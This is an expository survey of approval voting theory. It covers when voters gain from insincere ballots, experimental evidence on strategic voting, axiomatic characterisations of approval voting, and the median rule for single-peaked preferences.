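For three alternatives, they are still enough. Before the last voter votes, each alternative has the most votes, is exactly one vote behind, or is too far behind to win. At least one must have the most votes, so there are 3³ − 2³ = 19 possible situations. Endriss used a computer program to list the result of every ballot in each situation, and no insincere ballot gave the voter a better result than every sincere one.

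The result can fail if a chair breaks ties in a way that violates the conditions. Suppose the chair picks b from a tie between b and c, but picks c from any tie that includes both a and c. If c leads a and b by one vote each, every sincere ballot elects c, but a ballot naming only b elects b.

With four alternatives, a voter's best ballot can be insincere even under the five conditions. This can happen when the voter prefers a to b, b to c, and c to d, and the other voters give 9 votes to a, 10 to b, 9 to c and 10 to d.

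| Ballot | Result |
|---|---|
| {a} | a, b and d tie |
| {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {b} or {b, c} | b wins |
| {a, c} | all four tie |
| {c} | b, c and d tie |
| {b, d}, {a, b, d}, {b, c, d} or all four | b and d tie |
| {d}, {a, d}, {c, d} or {a, c, d} | d wins |

The last three results are clearly worse than a win for b, so the voter is choosing among the first three. Sincere ballots can produce two of these, but only the insincere ballot {a, c} produces the four-way tie. The voter therefore has a reason to be insincere if and only if they strictly prefer the four-way tie to both a win for b and a tie among a, b and d.

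This is the only one of the 65 possible situations with four alternatives in which an insincere ballot can be the best. The number of such exceptions grows to 10 with five alternatives, 63 with six, 321 with seven and 1,447 with eight.

There are no exceptions if an equal-chance lottery breaks ties and voters care about expected value. In the four-alternative case, suppose the voter prefers the four-way tie to the tie among a, b and d. Then adding c raises the average, so c is worth more than the average of all four. The voter also prefers the four-way tie to b, so that average is worth more than b. Then c would be better than b, which contradicts the voter's preference.

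Endriss proves the same for any number of alternatives, by a procedure that turns any ballot with gaps into a sincere one without lowering its expected value. Call the alternatives with the most votes from the others the leaders, and those exactly one vote behind the chasers. If the ballot includes a leader, only approved leaders can win, and the voter does at least as well by approving their favourite leader and everything they like better. Otherwise, all the leaders tie with the approved chasers. Take the best alternative that the voter skipped, x:

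- If x is too far behind to win, the voter can add it without changing anything.
- If x is a chaser and the voter approved a worse chaser, they can swap the two and improve the lottery. If they approved no worse chaser, the worse names on the ballot can't win and the voter can delete them.
- If x is a leader and at least as good as the lottery, the voter can approve their favourite leader and everything better. If x is worse than the lottery, so is every name below x, and deleting those names never lowers the average.

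Repeating these steps eventually leaves a ballot without gaps.

Voters who don't judge ties by their average also never need an insincere ballot if they are consistently optimistic or pessimistic. An optimist judges a tie by its best member, perhaps because they expect the chair to share their taste. If the best alternative that can still win is a leader, they approve it and everything they like better, and it wins. If it is a chaser, the same kind of ballot brings it into a tie, which an optimist values as much as an outright win. A pessimist judges a tie by its worst member. At least one leader is always among the winners, so a pessimist can't do better than a win for their favourite leader, which they get by approving that leader and everything they like better.

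*Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting* (Endriss, 2013) derives these cases from one theorem. The theorem assumes that a tied set is never better than its best member or worse than its worst, and it adds two conditions. *Replacement* requires that if a set contains a but not b, and the voter prefers b to a, then at least one of these changes leaves the set no worse: exchanging a for b, adding b, or removing a. *Deletion* requires that removing a member that is worse on its own than the whole set never makes the set worse. The theorem also covers voters who judge a tie only by its best and worst members, and voters who judge it by its median.

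All these results assume strict preferences. *Strongly sincere best responses under approval voting and arbitrary preferences* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2019) allows ties and uses a stronger form of sincerity. A ballot is strongly sincere if the voter strictly prefers every approved alternative to every unapproved one, so a voter who likes b and c equally must approve both or neither. Under a combination of standard assumptions about tied sets, some best response is always strongly sincere.

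When a voter is uncertain about the other ballots, the best ballot can have a gap, even with a lottery and expected values. Endriss reduces Brams and Fishburn's example to a single other voter, who tosses a coin between {a, b} and {c, d}. The best reply is still {a, c}. But the example depends on the other voter approving a and b together, or c and d together. In the economist Jean-François Laslier's model of large electorates, voters consider only the chance of a tie between two front-runners, and their best ballots are always sincere. So gaps are mainly a concern in small committees and in elections where blocs of voters support the same alternatives.

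### Niemi's criticism

The voter in the first example still has to guess. The political scientist Richard Niemi made this central to an attack on approval voting in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting* (1984). He calls two-level preferences "contrived and empirically unlikely" and writes that without them "the existence of multiple sincere strategies almost begs voters to behave strategically."

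Defenders of approval voting reply that voters rarely need an insincere ballot. Niemi conceded this, and Endriss points out that the same article states that voters under approval voting are "never urged to vote insincerely". Lehtinen compares the two positions in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting*. They are compatible because defenders count ballots with gaps, which are rare, while critics count decisions that depend on what other people will do, which are common for anyone with a middle choice.

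Niemi is right under the definition of strategyproofness used here, since a voter with a middle choice has no ballot that is best in every situation. Endriss agrees that choosing among sincere ballots is often worthwhile and claims only that voters can ignore the insincere ones. Ignoring them still simplifies the choice. Someone with a strict ranking of eight alternatives has 254 approval ballots besides the empty and the full one, and only seven are sincere. The voter has to decide where on the ranking to draw a line, and can always include their favourite.

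But where voters draw that line can decide the election. Suppose three voters prefer a to b and b to c, and two prefer b to c and c to a. If everyone approves only their favourite, a wins by three votes to two. If the first three also approve b, b wins by five votes to three. Every ballot is sincere in both cases, yet a majority prefers a to b. This can't happen with two-level preferences, because honest approval ballots then always elect a Condorcet winner. Niemi shows that the guarantee also fails when voters with more levels act on correct expectations about one another. Under a certain condition, such voters can always elect a Condorcet winner, but they must sometimes vote for candidates they disapprove of.

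How often this matters depends on how many voters have a middle choice. Brams and Fishburn expected many voters to have two or three levels of preference when there are few candidates. But by their theorem, voters with three levels can remain sincere and yet, unlike voters with two, still have to guess whether to approve their middle choice.

Niemi's criticism also suggests looking for sincere ballots that voters have shortened strategically. A voter who wants to help a against b will drop b from a sincere ballot, and the shorter ballot will still be sincere. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, conclude that most strategic approval voting takes this form, including votes for a single name. Certain rules with a threshold for winning make single-name votes especially likely, and coalitions give their members another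 reason to shorten their ballots. Counting insincere ballots will therefore miss most strategic voting.

### Laboratory experiments

To recognise an insincere ballot, a researcher has to know the voter's preference. *Laboratory Experiments on Approval Voting* (Laslier, 2010) explains that experimenters can create this preference by paying participants different amounts depending on which alternative wins. Because the experimenter sets the preferences, these experiments can show how people vote when they have a given number of preference levels, but not how many levels people have in real elections.

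In an experiment at the University of Cologne, 120 students voted in groups of six, and the researchers analysed the ballots of 115. Each group held ten elections under plurality and ten under approval voting, with four alternatives that were worth different amounts to each participant. Everyone saw what each alternative would pay every member of the group, but nobody learned any results until the end. In some rounds, participants received a bonus that shrank every second until they voted.

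| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere ballots, plurality | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| Sincere ballots, approval voting | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| Average number of names approved, out of four | 1.86 | 1.71 |

Across both conditions, about one in six approval ballots was insincere, compared with about one in three plurality ballots. Random choice doesn't explain the difference, since the share of possible ballots that are sincere is similar for both (1 of 4 plurality ballots and 4 of 15 non-empty approval ballots). Under plurality, most insincere voters chose their second-best alternative, as voter 3 did in the first example. With an approval ballot, they could have supported both that alternative and their favourite.

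Some of the insincere approval ballots may have been good strategic responses to uncertainty, since participants didn't know how the others would vote. But hurrying people made plurality ballots significantly more sincere and had no such effect on approval ballots. We would expect this if voters desert their favourite under plurality after some thought, while insincere approval ballots mostly have other causes.

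One such cause is that people care about more than their own payment. The researchers also asked participants to rank the alternatives, under a rule that gave them no reason to lie. Only 73 percent of the rankings matched the payments exactly. Measured against these reported rankings, 80.4 percent of approval ballots were sincere without time pressure and 79.1 percent with it. Misjudging participants' preferences therefore can't account for most of the insincere ballots, though simple mistakes may account for some.

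People in a hurry approved fewer alternatives, even though the alternatives were worth the same amounts in both conditions. Inferring preferences from ballot length can therefore be misleading.

A sincere ballot can also be strategic, so the share of sincere ballots doesn't measure how often people vote strategically. A larger experiment by Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2009), *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, comes closer to measuring this. It had 734 participants in 23 sessions in Lille, Montreal and Paris, and six of the Paris sessions included four elections each under approval voting. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant also had a position and earned 20 euros minus the distance to the winner. The experimenters announced the vote counts after each election, so participants could see who was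 in contention.

Nobody in this experiment could have had a two-level preference. A participant at position 11 earned 19, 17, 15, 12 or 10 euros depending on the winner. Of the 21 possible positions, 18 gave five different payments, positions 8 and 12 gave four each, and position 10 gave three.

Blais and colleagues tested the theory that each voter maximises their expected payment given how the others vote. The theory predicted individual approval ballots very well but did poorly for two-round elections, where the best vote is hard to work out. People with many levels of preference thus vote much as Niemi feared, at least when they have money at stake and know the standings. Even so, the centrist candidate, who was the Condorcet winner, won 79 percent of the approval elections, compared with 49 percent under plurality. But the candidates in this experiment were positioned along a line, which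 made the centrist an obvious compromise, and other sets of alternatives may not offer one.

### Experiments at real elections

According to *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, there is hardly any research outside the laboratory on how often people vote strategically with approval ballots. Voters in field experiments have real preferences, but researchers cannot observe them directly.

The best-known field experiment with approval ballots took place alongside the 2002 French presidential election. Balinski, Laraki, Laslier and Van der Straeten ran it with 5,000 voters, and *Framed Field Experiments* (2010) describes it. Such experiments take place on the same day and at the same site as the official vote, and any official voter can take part. Participants understood the approval ballot and readily accepted it, and the candidates finished in a different order than in the official first round.

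This design can show how many names people approve when the candidates are real. Because the ballots are anonymous and come without a ranking, researchers can't tell whether an individual ballot was sincere. They also can't tell whether someone shortened their list, since the full list is unknown. The participants chose to take part, and they had less reason to be strategic than in an official vote because their approval ballots elected nobody.

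Jacques Chirac and Jean-Marie Le Pen turned a larger share of their approvals into official votes than the other candidates did. The totals fit three explanations: some voters may have liked one of these two more than the other candidates they approved, which would mean they had more than two levels of preference; they may have liked all their approved candidates equally but voted for a likely winner; or supporters of Chirac and Le Pen may have approved fewer other candidates.

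Comparing a voter's approval ballot with the same voter's single-choice ballot can help show whether they preferred one approved candidate to another. Members of The Institute of Management Sciences, a professional society, received an experimental approval ballot along with their official single-choice ballot. Two contests had three candidates for one office, and a third had five candidates for two positions. Approval voting would have produced different winners in two of the three contests. A researcher can take the voters who approved both a and b and see which of the two they chose on the single-choice ballot. If nearly all chose a, and b had an equally good chance of winning, they probably preferred a. An even split is harder to interpret, because every voter may have been indifferent, or half may have preferred a and half b.

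The *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) warns that in data from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on local projects, the number of approvals per ballot is sometimes a consequence of the official rules and not of the voters' choice. If voters are told to choose up to five projects, many ballots with five names are weak evidence of how many projects people like. The guide also reports that researchers who simulate approval ballots from rankings have no agreed way to decide how many top alternatives each voter should approve.

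### Signs that the assumption fails

A designer who can run a survey or a trial vote can look for behaviour that voters with only two levels of preference should not show. Each such behaviour has at least one explanation other than voters having more than two levels.

| What the designer sees | Why it counts against two levels | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| In a survey that allows ties, voters name one favourite among the alternatives they approved. | A voter with two levels likes them all equally. | The question may prompt people to invent a favourite. |
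| Voters change their approvals after seeing a different forecast of the result. | With two levels, the best ballot doesn't depend on the other votes. | The forecast may have changed what voters think of the alternatives. |
| Ballots become shorter when two alternatives with many shared supporters take the lead. | Voters are dropping one of the two to help the other. | Voters may have learned something bad about one of them. |
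| Voters who approve both front-runners nearly all choose the same one on a single-choice ballot. | With two levels, they would have no preference between the two. | One front-runner may have looked much more likely to win. |
| A voter approves one alternative but not another that they rank higher. | With two or three levels, no admissible ballot has a gap. | The voter may have made a mistake. |

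The second sign offers the cleanest test because a designer can produce it on purpose. In a trial vote, the designer can randomly split the participants into two equal groups and show the first a forecast in which a and b lead and the second a forecast in which b and c lead. Both groups then rate the alternatives as well as vote. If the two groups' ratings agree but people who prefer a to b and b to c approve b more often in the second group, they are responding to the standings.

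Short ballots alone don't show that voters have more than two levels of preference. A voter with two levels may like only one alternative, and in Cologne time pressure alone shortened the lists. Gaps are also a poor guide, because a group in which everyone has three levels has no reason to produce any. The kind of alternatives is more informative. People choosing a meeting time may find some times possible and the rest impossible, but people choosing a point on a scale, such as a tax rate, usually like alternatives less the further they are from their favourite.

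Ratings also help to judge how serious a failure is. Suppose a voter rates a at 10, b at 9 and c at 0. The formula for the middle choice implies that they gain by leaving out b only when they are at least 90 percent sure that b's rival will be a and not c. If they rate b at 5 instead, they need to be only slightly more than 50 percent sure. Ratings near the middle of the scale are therefore a stronger warning than small differences among the top ones.

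## Choosing one winner

If every voter has only two levels of preference, approval voting is one of many strategyproof and unanimous rules for electing a single winner. Some of the others favour one alternative, and some give one voter all the power. A designer therefore needs further conditions to justify choosing approval voting over the others.

### Four rules applied to the same ballots

Suppose seven voters cast these ballots over the alternatives a, b, c and d.

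| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | b, d | a, d | b, c | b, c | b, c | a, c | a, c |

Four strategyproof rules elect four different winners:

- *Approval voting* elects c, which has five approvals. The others have three (a), four (b) and two (d).
- *Weighted approval voting* multiplies each alternative's approvals by a weight that the designer sets before the vote. If b has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, b wins with 8 points against 5 for c.
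- A *quota rule* goes through the alternatives in a fixed order and elects the first one that at least q voters approve. If there is none, it elects a default. With alphabetical order, a quota of 3 and d as the default, a wins.
- A *serial dictatorship* narrows the set of alternatives voter by voter. Voter 1 keeps b and d, and voter 2 then keeps only d, which wins. A voter who likes none of the remaining alternatives leaves the set unchanged. If several alternatives remain at the end, a fixed order picks one.

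All four rules are unanimous. If every voter names only x, then x has all the approvals, meets any quota from 1 to 7, and is the only alternative voter 1 keeps. Weighted approval voting needs positive weights for this, since an alternative with weight zero can at best tie.

All four are strategyproof for the same reason. Each rule gives every alternative a score that depends only on which voters approve it and never falls when another voter approves it. The alternative with the highest score wins, with ties broken by a fixed order. Suppose a voter votes honestly and y, an alternative they dislike, wins. A false ballot can't lower y's score, because the voter wasn't approving y. It can't raise the score of any alternative they like, because they were already approving all of those. So y stays ahead of everything the voter likes, and the winner is still an alternative they dislike.

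Each of the four rules uses a score of this kind.

| Rule | Score of an alternative | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Number of approvals | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted approval voting | Approvals times weight | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Quota rule | 1 with at least three approvals; otherwise ½ for the default and 0 for the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Serial dictatorship | Sum of its supporters' weights, which are 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 | 35 | 92 | 31 | 96 |

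The serial dictatorship is an extreme case of the voter-weighted approval voting in *The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences*. Each voter's weight is larger than the combined weight of all later voters, so later voters can only choose among alternatives that earlier voters left tied.

The rules differ in their other properties. Strong unanimity again means that if some alternatives are on every ballot, one of them must win.

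| Rule | Anonymous | Neutral | Strongly unanimous | Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Yes | Except in ties | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted approval voting, b counts double | Yes | No | No | No |
| Quota of 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Serial dictatorship | No | Except in ties | Yes | Yes |

To see why the two middle rules are inefficient, suppose all seven voters approve c, four of them also approve b, and three of them also approve a. Doubling b's approvals gives it 8 points against 7 for c, so b wins. The quota rule elects a because it stops at the first alternative with three approvals. In both cases, every voter approves c, but some do not approve the winner.

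A quota rule can still make sense if the designer cares more about the order than about the size of the majority. A committee might list projects from cheapest to most expensive and fund the first one with enough support. But it has to choose the quota carefully. On the original seven ballots, a quota of 4 elects b, a quota of 5 elects c, and a quota of 6 or 7 elects the default, which only two voters like.

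In *Weighted Approval Voting*, Massó and Vorsatz (2008) proposed weighting alternatives when they differ objectively, for example in seniority, and the group agrees that the difference should matter. They observe that with dichotomous preferences every choice of positive weights is strategyproof, but only equal weights are efficient. With n voters, an alternative b can beat an alternative c that everyone likes if b's weight is more than n/(n − 1) times c's. For 101 voters, a weight advantage of just over one percent is enough. The more unequal the weights, the more often the winner is liked by fewer people than another alternative.

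### How tie-breaking can spoil the proof

The tie-breaking order still has to be independent of the ballots, but voters don't have to know it. An honest ballot is optimal under every order, so the designer can keep the order secret or draw it at random. A random order gives each tied alternative the same chance of winning. Approval voting is therefore also strategyproof when a lottery with equal chances breaks ties, in the sense that no false ballot gives the voter a better chance of a liked winner.

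Trouble starts when the designer tries to use additional information from the ballots to break ties more sensibly. Erdamar, Sanver and Sato (2016), in *Evaluationwise strategy-proofness*, study ballots on which voters rank all the alternatives and also draw a line between the acceptable and the unacceptable ones. They count a lie as a gain only if it replaces an unacceptable winner with an acceptable one. Consider the following rule. Find the alternatives with the most approvals, discard any that every voter ranks below some other alternative, and elect the alphabetically first of the rest. Their example has three voters:

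| | Acceptable, best first | Unacceptable, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | c, a | b |
| Voter 2 | b | c, a |
| Voter 3 | c, b, a | |

All three alternatives have two approvals. Everyone ranks c above a, so the rule discards a and elects b, which voter 1 finds unacceptable. If voter 1 falsely ranks a above c, the rule no longer discards a, and a wins the alphabetical tie-break. Voter 1 gains without changing any approvals. The proof fails here because whether a can win now depends on both who approves it and how voters rank it against c.

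A better tie-breaking rule can't always solve this problem. Erdamar and colleagues prove that if the number of voters is even and voters may have any ranking, no rule for such ballots is anonymous, efficient with respect to the rankings, and safe from this kind of manipulation. They leave open the case of an odd number of voters.

They do find two solutions. The first gives up a little anonymity. With at least three voters, the designer lists all possible groups of voters in a fixed order. If several efficient alternatives tie, the winner is the one whose group of supporters comes first on the list. The second keeps anonymity but uses the rankings only when all voters have the same favourite, which then wins. Otherwise, the alphabetically first of the most approved alternatives wins, even if everyone ranks some other alternative above it.

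The list of groups also works for ordinary approval ballots. A familiar special case is a chair with a casting vote. If ties go to an alternative that the chair approves, the chair's approval in effect counts as one and a half votes, and the rule is still based on scores. A casting vote treats alternatives equally but favours the chair, whereas an alphabetical tie-break favours some alternatives instead. A rule that always returns one winner can't avoid both kinds of favouritism, as the two-voter example at the beginning showed.

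### Is there a complete list?

Some strategyproof rules don't use scores. In one such rule, the winner must be an alternative that voter 1 approves, and voter 1's ballot determines who chooses it. If voter 1 reports {a, b} or {c, d}, voter 2 chooses from that set. Otherwise, voter 3 chooses from the set voter 1 reports. Nobody gains by lying, because voter 1 gets an alternative they like by reporting honestly, and voters 2 and 3 can't affect who chooses.

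| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Who chooses | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {a} | {b} | Voter 2 | a, ahead of b |
| {b, c} | {c} | {b} | Voter 3 | b, ahead of c |
| {c, d} | {c} | {d} | Voter 2 | c, ahead of d |
| {a, d} | {a} | {d} | Voter 3 | d, ahead of a |

Each alternative appears in two rows of the last column and has the same supporters in both. If the rule used scores, each alternative would therefore have the same score in both rows. Then a would be ahead of b, b ahead of c, c ahead of d, and d ahead of a, which is impossible.

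Rules like this one make it hard to list every strategyproof rule. Erdamar and colleagues reported in 2016 that they knew of no full description of the strategyproof single-winner rules on the dichotomous domain, even for anonymous rules, and called this gap surprising. Researchers know more about rules under which only two alternatives can ever win, the subject of *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference* (2020). For three or more possible winners, a designer can use the scoring argument to show that a rule is strategyproof, but must check rules that don't fit the argument individually.

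### Vorsatz's theorem

Nobody has described all the strategyproof rules, but several theorems give conditions that only approval voting satisfies. In these theorems, the rule may return all tied alternatives, so it can be both anonymous and neutral. Vorsatz proves that with dichotomous preferences, approval voting is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral, strategyproof and strictly monotone.

Strict monotonicity requires that if x is among the winners and another voter adds x to their ballot, with no other change, x must win alone. Rules that ignore some votes violate this condition.

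The next table shows that each of the four conditions is necessary. Here a rule is strategyproof if voting honestly maximizes a voter's chance of getting a winner they like when an equal-chance lottery breaks ties.

| Condition given up | A rule that meets the other three |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Approval voting in which voter 1's ballot counts twice |
| Neutrality | Weighted approval voting with unequal positive weights |
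| Strict monotonicity | Return every alternative with at least q approvals, or all alternatives if none has that many |
| Strategyproofness | Divide each voter's single vote equally among the alternatives they approve |

Dividing a voter's one vote equally among the alternatives on the ballot violates strategyproofness because each added alternative reduces the share the others receive. Suppose voter 1 likes a and b, and the other ballots are {a, d} and {c}. If voter 1 is honest, a and c tie with one vote each. If voter 1 leaves out b, a wins alone with one and a half votes.

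Vorsatz presents the theorem as an extension of Kenneth May's 1952 result that, with two alternatives, majority voting is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and responsive to every change of opinion. The approval count extends majority voting to any number of alternatives, since it agrees with every head-to-head vote. But with more than two alternatives, a rule could let approvals of z affect the comparison between x and y, as dividing the vote does. In a 2006 working paper of the same title, Vorsatz proves the theorem using a result that links strategyproofness to the ranking behind the rule. For a strategyproof rule, the ranking of x against y must depend only on how voters compare those two, and it must respond to approvals in the right direction.

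Other conditions can replace strategyproofness in singling out approval voting. Massó and Vorsatz recount that Baigent and Xu used a condition on exchanges. If one voter approves x but not y, another approves y but not x, and they exchange these approvals, the winners must stay the same. Approval voting is the only rule that satisfies this condition, neutrality and strict monotonicity. Vorsatz proves a related result in which efficiency replaces strict monotonicity. A designer can therefore defend approval voting even to people who don't care about manipulation.

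### Combining electorates

Brandl and Peters (2022), in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, give eight characterisations of approval voting. All of them compare elections with different voters, and all follow from one base theorem, which says that approval voting is the only rule with these three properties:

- *Consistency.* If two separate electorates have some winners in common, exactly those common winners win when the electorates vote together.
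- *Faithfulness.* If there is only one voter, the winners are the alternatives on that voter's ballot.
- *Disjoint equality.* If there are two voters and their ballots have no alternative in common, everything on either ballot wins.

The base theorem's conditions exclude the same kinds of rule, although strategyproofness does not appear in the theorem. Faithfulness excludes unequal positive weights on the alternatives, since a lone voter who approves a and b would then elect only the one with the larger weight. Disjoint equality excludes counting one voter's ballot twice. Consistency excludes the rule that returns every alternative with at least three approvals. If a has three approvals in each of two districts, while b has three in one and two in the other, only a wins in both districts, but both a and b win when the districts are combined.

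The proof adds voters who cancel out differences between ballots. Take the seven ballots from the beginning of this section, and suppose some rule with the three properties elects b, although c has more approvals. If a ballot contains exactly one of b and c, we add a partner ballot that contains only the other. A ballot with neither gets the partner {b, c}, and a ballot with both needs no partner.

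| Original ballot | Partner | Winners in this small group |
|---|---|---|
| {b, d} | {c} | b, c, d |
| {a, d} | {b, c} | a, b, c, d |
| {b, c}, three times | none | b, c |
| {a, c}, twice | {b} each | a, b, c |

The winners in the last column follow from disjoint equality and faithfulness. Only b and c win in every group, so by consistency both win when all eleven voters vote together.

The four partners' ballots are {c}, {b, c}, {b} and {b}. Together, {c} and one {b} elect both b and c, and so does {b, c} alone. The remaining {b} elects only b. By consistency, the four partners on their own elect only b.

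If the original seven voters also elected b, then b would be the only winner common to both electorates, so b alone would have to win the combined election. But we have just seen that c wins it too, so the original seven can't elect b.

The same construction works for any ballots. Let x be an alternative with the most approvals and y an alternative that the rule elects. Since x has at least as many approvals as y, the partners contain at least as many ballots {y} as ballots {x}, so they elect y. The original voters also elect y, so the winners of the combined election are exactly the alternatives that both electorates elect. The combined election elects x and y, so each electorate must also elect x. The rule therefore elects every alternative with the most approvals. The partners elect x only if they contain equally many ballots {x} and {y}, which means that x and y have equally many approvals.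 The rule therefore elects only alternatives with the most approvals. If every ballot contains both x and y, there are no partners, and the result follows from faithfulness and consistency.

Another of Brandl and Peters's characterisations replaces disjoint equality with strategyproofness. A rule that is anonymous, neutral, consistent, faithful and strategyproof must be approval voting. This result assumes consistency and faithfulness instead of the strict monotonicity in Vorsatz's theorem. Brandl and Peters also show that every condition in each of their eight lists is necessary.

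These theorems take the ballots as given, which a reviewer of *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* considers their weak point. The reviewer follows Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who object that approval could mean "at least acceptable" or "at least good". Suppose five voters judge two candidates, A and B:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
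| A | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | good | good |
| B | poor | acceptable | good | good | very good |

If voters approve every candidate they find at least acceptable, A wins by five votes to four. If they approve only those they find at least good, B wins by three votes to two. The reviewer concludes that approval voting gives arbitrary outcomes. The example doesn't refute the theorems, because voters 3 and 5 prefer some acceptable candidates to others. But the wording on the ballot can decide the election when preferences have more than two levels.

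### Deriving the approval ballot

The theorems so far assume that voters cast approval ballots. This makes it hard to compare approval voting with rules that use other ballots, such as the Borda rule, under which an alternative gets one point from each voter for every alternative that voter ranks below it. Ceron and Gonzalez therefore let a ballot be any signal, such as a ranking, a list of grades or a coloured card, and ask which conditions still lead to approval voting.

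They begin with three conditions. The first is consistency, as before. The second, unbiasedness, combines a form of anonymity with a form of neutrality. It requires that if some electorate can produce a result, other voters can produce the same result with the alternatives' names exchanged. The third is that no single voter overrides the rest, so when one voter joins an electorate, at least one previous winner must remain a winner.

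The Borda rule violates the third condition. If the only voter ranks a first, b second and c third, a wins with two points. When a second voter ranks b first, c second and a third, b wins alone with three points. Under approval voting, a new ballot adds at most one vote to any alternative, so an alternative that was losing can tie with the previous winners but can't overtake them.

Ceron and Gonzalez prove that the three conditions together characterise what they call endorsement rules. Such a rule translates each ballot into a set of endorsed alternatives and elects those with the most endorsements. Nothing else on the ballot affects the result. Plurality, approval voting and every system that limits how many names a voter can list are endorsement rules.

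Two more conditions leave only approval voting:

- *Opposite opinions.* For every ballot, another voter can cast one that cancels it, so that the two together leave all alternatives tied.
- *Refinement.* A voter who can endorse some set of alternatives can also endorse any smaller non-empty part of it.

Plurality without an option to abstain violates the condition on opposite opinions. With three alternatives, the only way to cancel a vote for a is to endorse both b and c, which a single-choice ballot doesn't allow. Negative voting, which lets voters name one alternative or all but one, satisfies the condition. But with four alternatives it violates refinement, because a voter can endorse {b, c, d} but not {b, c}.

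The five conditions don't involve preferences, so the theorem justifies approval voting without assuming that voters have only two levels of preference. For the same reason, it can't show that voters have no reason to lie. The ballot also doesn't have to look like an approval ballot. Voters could grade each candidate from 0 to 10, and the rule could count every grade above 6 as an approval. A voter with only two levels of preference has no reason to misreport on such a ballot, provided they know the threshold. Ceron and Gonzalez cite experimental evidence that voters value being able to express more than two levels even if the extra detail doesn't affect the winner, and that the labels on the ballot can change the result.

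### When the group's verdict must also have two levels

An approval count does more than find a winner, because it also ranks all the alternatives. Maniquet and Mongin (2015), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, study this ranking. They assume at least three alternatives and voters with two-level preferences, and ask which ways of forming a group ranking meet four conditions:

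- The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each voter compares x and y. This is Arrow's independence condition.
- The ranking doesn't depend on which voter holds which preference.
- If every voter is indifferent between x and y, so is the group.
- If every voter prefers x to y, so does the group.

Ranking the alternatives by number of approvals is the only method that qualifies. Arrow's impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it requires voters to have more than two levels of preference.

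The impossibility returns if the group's ranking may also have only two levels. A panel might have to sort applicants into "recommended" and "not recommended", for example. The obvious method is to put the alternatives with the most approvals in the upper level and everything else in the lower one. Maniquet and Mongin show with two voters that this violates independence:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Upper level | Lower level |
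|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | {a} | {c} | a, c | b |
| After | {a, c} | {c} | c | a, b |

Voter 1 still prefers a to b, and voter 2 still dislikes both. Yet the group goes from ranking a above b to treating them as equal, only because voter 1 now also likes c. With three levels, the group could have put c first, a second and b third.

No other method avoids the problem. Maniquet and Mongin prove that if the group's ranking may have at most two levels, every method that meets the first and last of the four conditions has a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's. The proof looks for the smallest group of voters who always get their way when they agree. Suppose it has at least two members, and divide it into two parts. Everyone in one part likes only x, everyone in the other part likes x and z, and all remaining voters like only y. The whole group prefers x to y, so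 x ranks above y. There are then two possibilities:

1. If z also ranks above y, the voters who like x and z have got their way against everyone else, since only they prefer z to y.
2. If z doesn't rank above y, then x ranks above z. Only the voters who like x alone prefer x to z, so they have got their way.

With two levels, a group of voters that gets its way once in this manner always does. Either possibility therefore produces a smaller group that always gets its way, which contradicts the assumption that we started with the smallest such group. So the smallest group has one member. This last step fails under the ordinary approval count, because a few voters can win when everyone else is indifferent but lose when others oppose them.

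Maniquet and Mongin point out that their impossibility result has no counterpart for rules that only choose a winner, so it doesn't count against using approval voting for that purpose. A two-level ranking with c alone on top implies that the group considers a and b equally bad, but electing c doesn't. A panel that has to publish a verdict on every applicant can avoid the problem by publishing the approval counts instead of two lists.

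## Choosing one winner when the alternatives lie on a line

Approval voting is truthful only if voters have two levels of preference. When the alternatives have a natural order, as starting times and tax rates do, a rule can be truthful even for voters with many levels, provided each voter likes alternatives less the further they are from a favourite. Single-choice ballots are enough for such a rule. Truthful rules also exist for voters who would rather report a range, but these rules are harder to describe.

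### The median rule

Suppose five people choose a starting time for dinner, in half-hour steps from 18:00 to 21:00. A voter's preference is single-peaked if they have one favourite time and, of any two times on the same side of it, prefer the nearer one. If their favourite is 19:30, they prefer 19:00 to 18:30, and 20:00 to 20:30. The definition in Weymark (2011), *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, doesn't specify how they compare times on opposite sides of 19:30, such as 19:00 and 20:30. The alternatives don't have to be numbers. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) also mentions candidates on a left-right spectrum and grades from "Great" to "Terrible".

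With three times x, y and z in that order, a single-peaked ranking cannot put y last, so only four of the six strict rankings are single-peaked. The two-voter proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem needed a voter who ranks x first, z second and y third, and that ranking is not single-peaked if y is the middle time.

Under the median rule, each voter names a favourite and the middle one wins. If five voters' favourite dinner times are 18:00, 18:30, 19:30, 20:30 and 21:00, dinner starts at 19:30. The voter who wants 20:30 can't make dinner later by naming a different time. Naming 21:00 leaves 19:30 in the middle, and naming a time before 19:30 makes dinner earlier.

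The average of the five favourites is also 19:30, but a rule that elects the average is not strategyproof, because the same voter could move it to 19:36 by naming 21:00. *Unanimous Implementation* (Núñez and Xefteris, 2016) describes this as a fundamental problem with averaging, since voters do best by announcing extreme positions.

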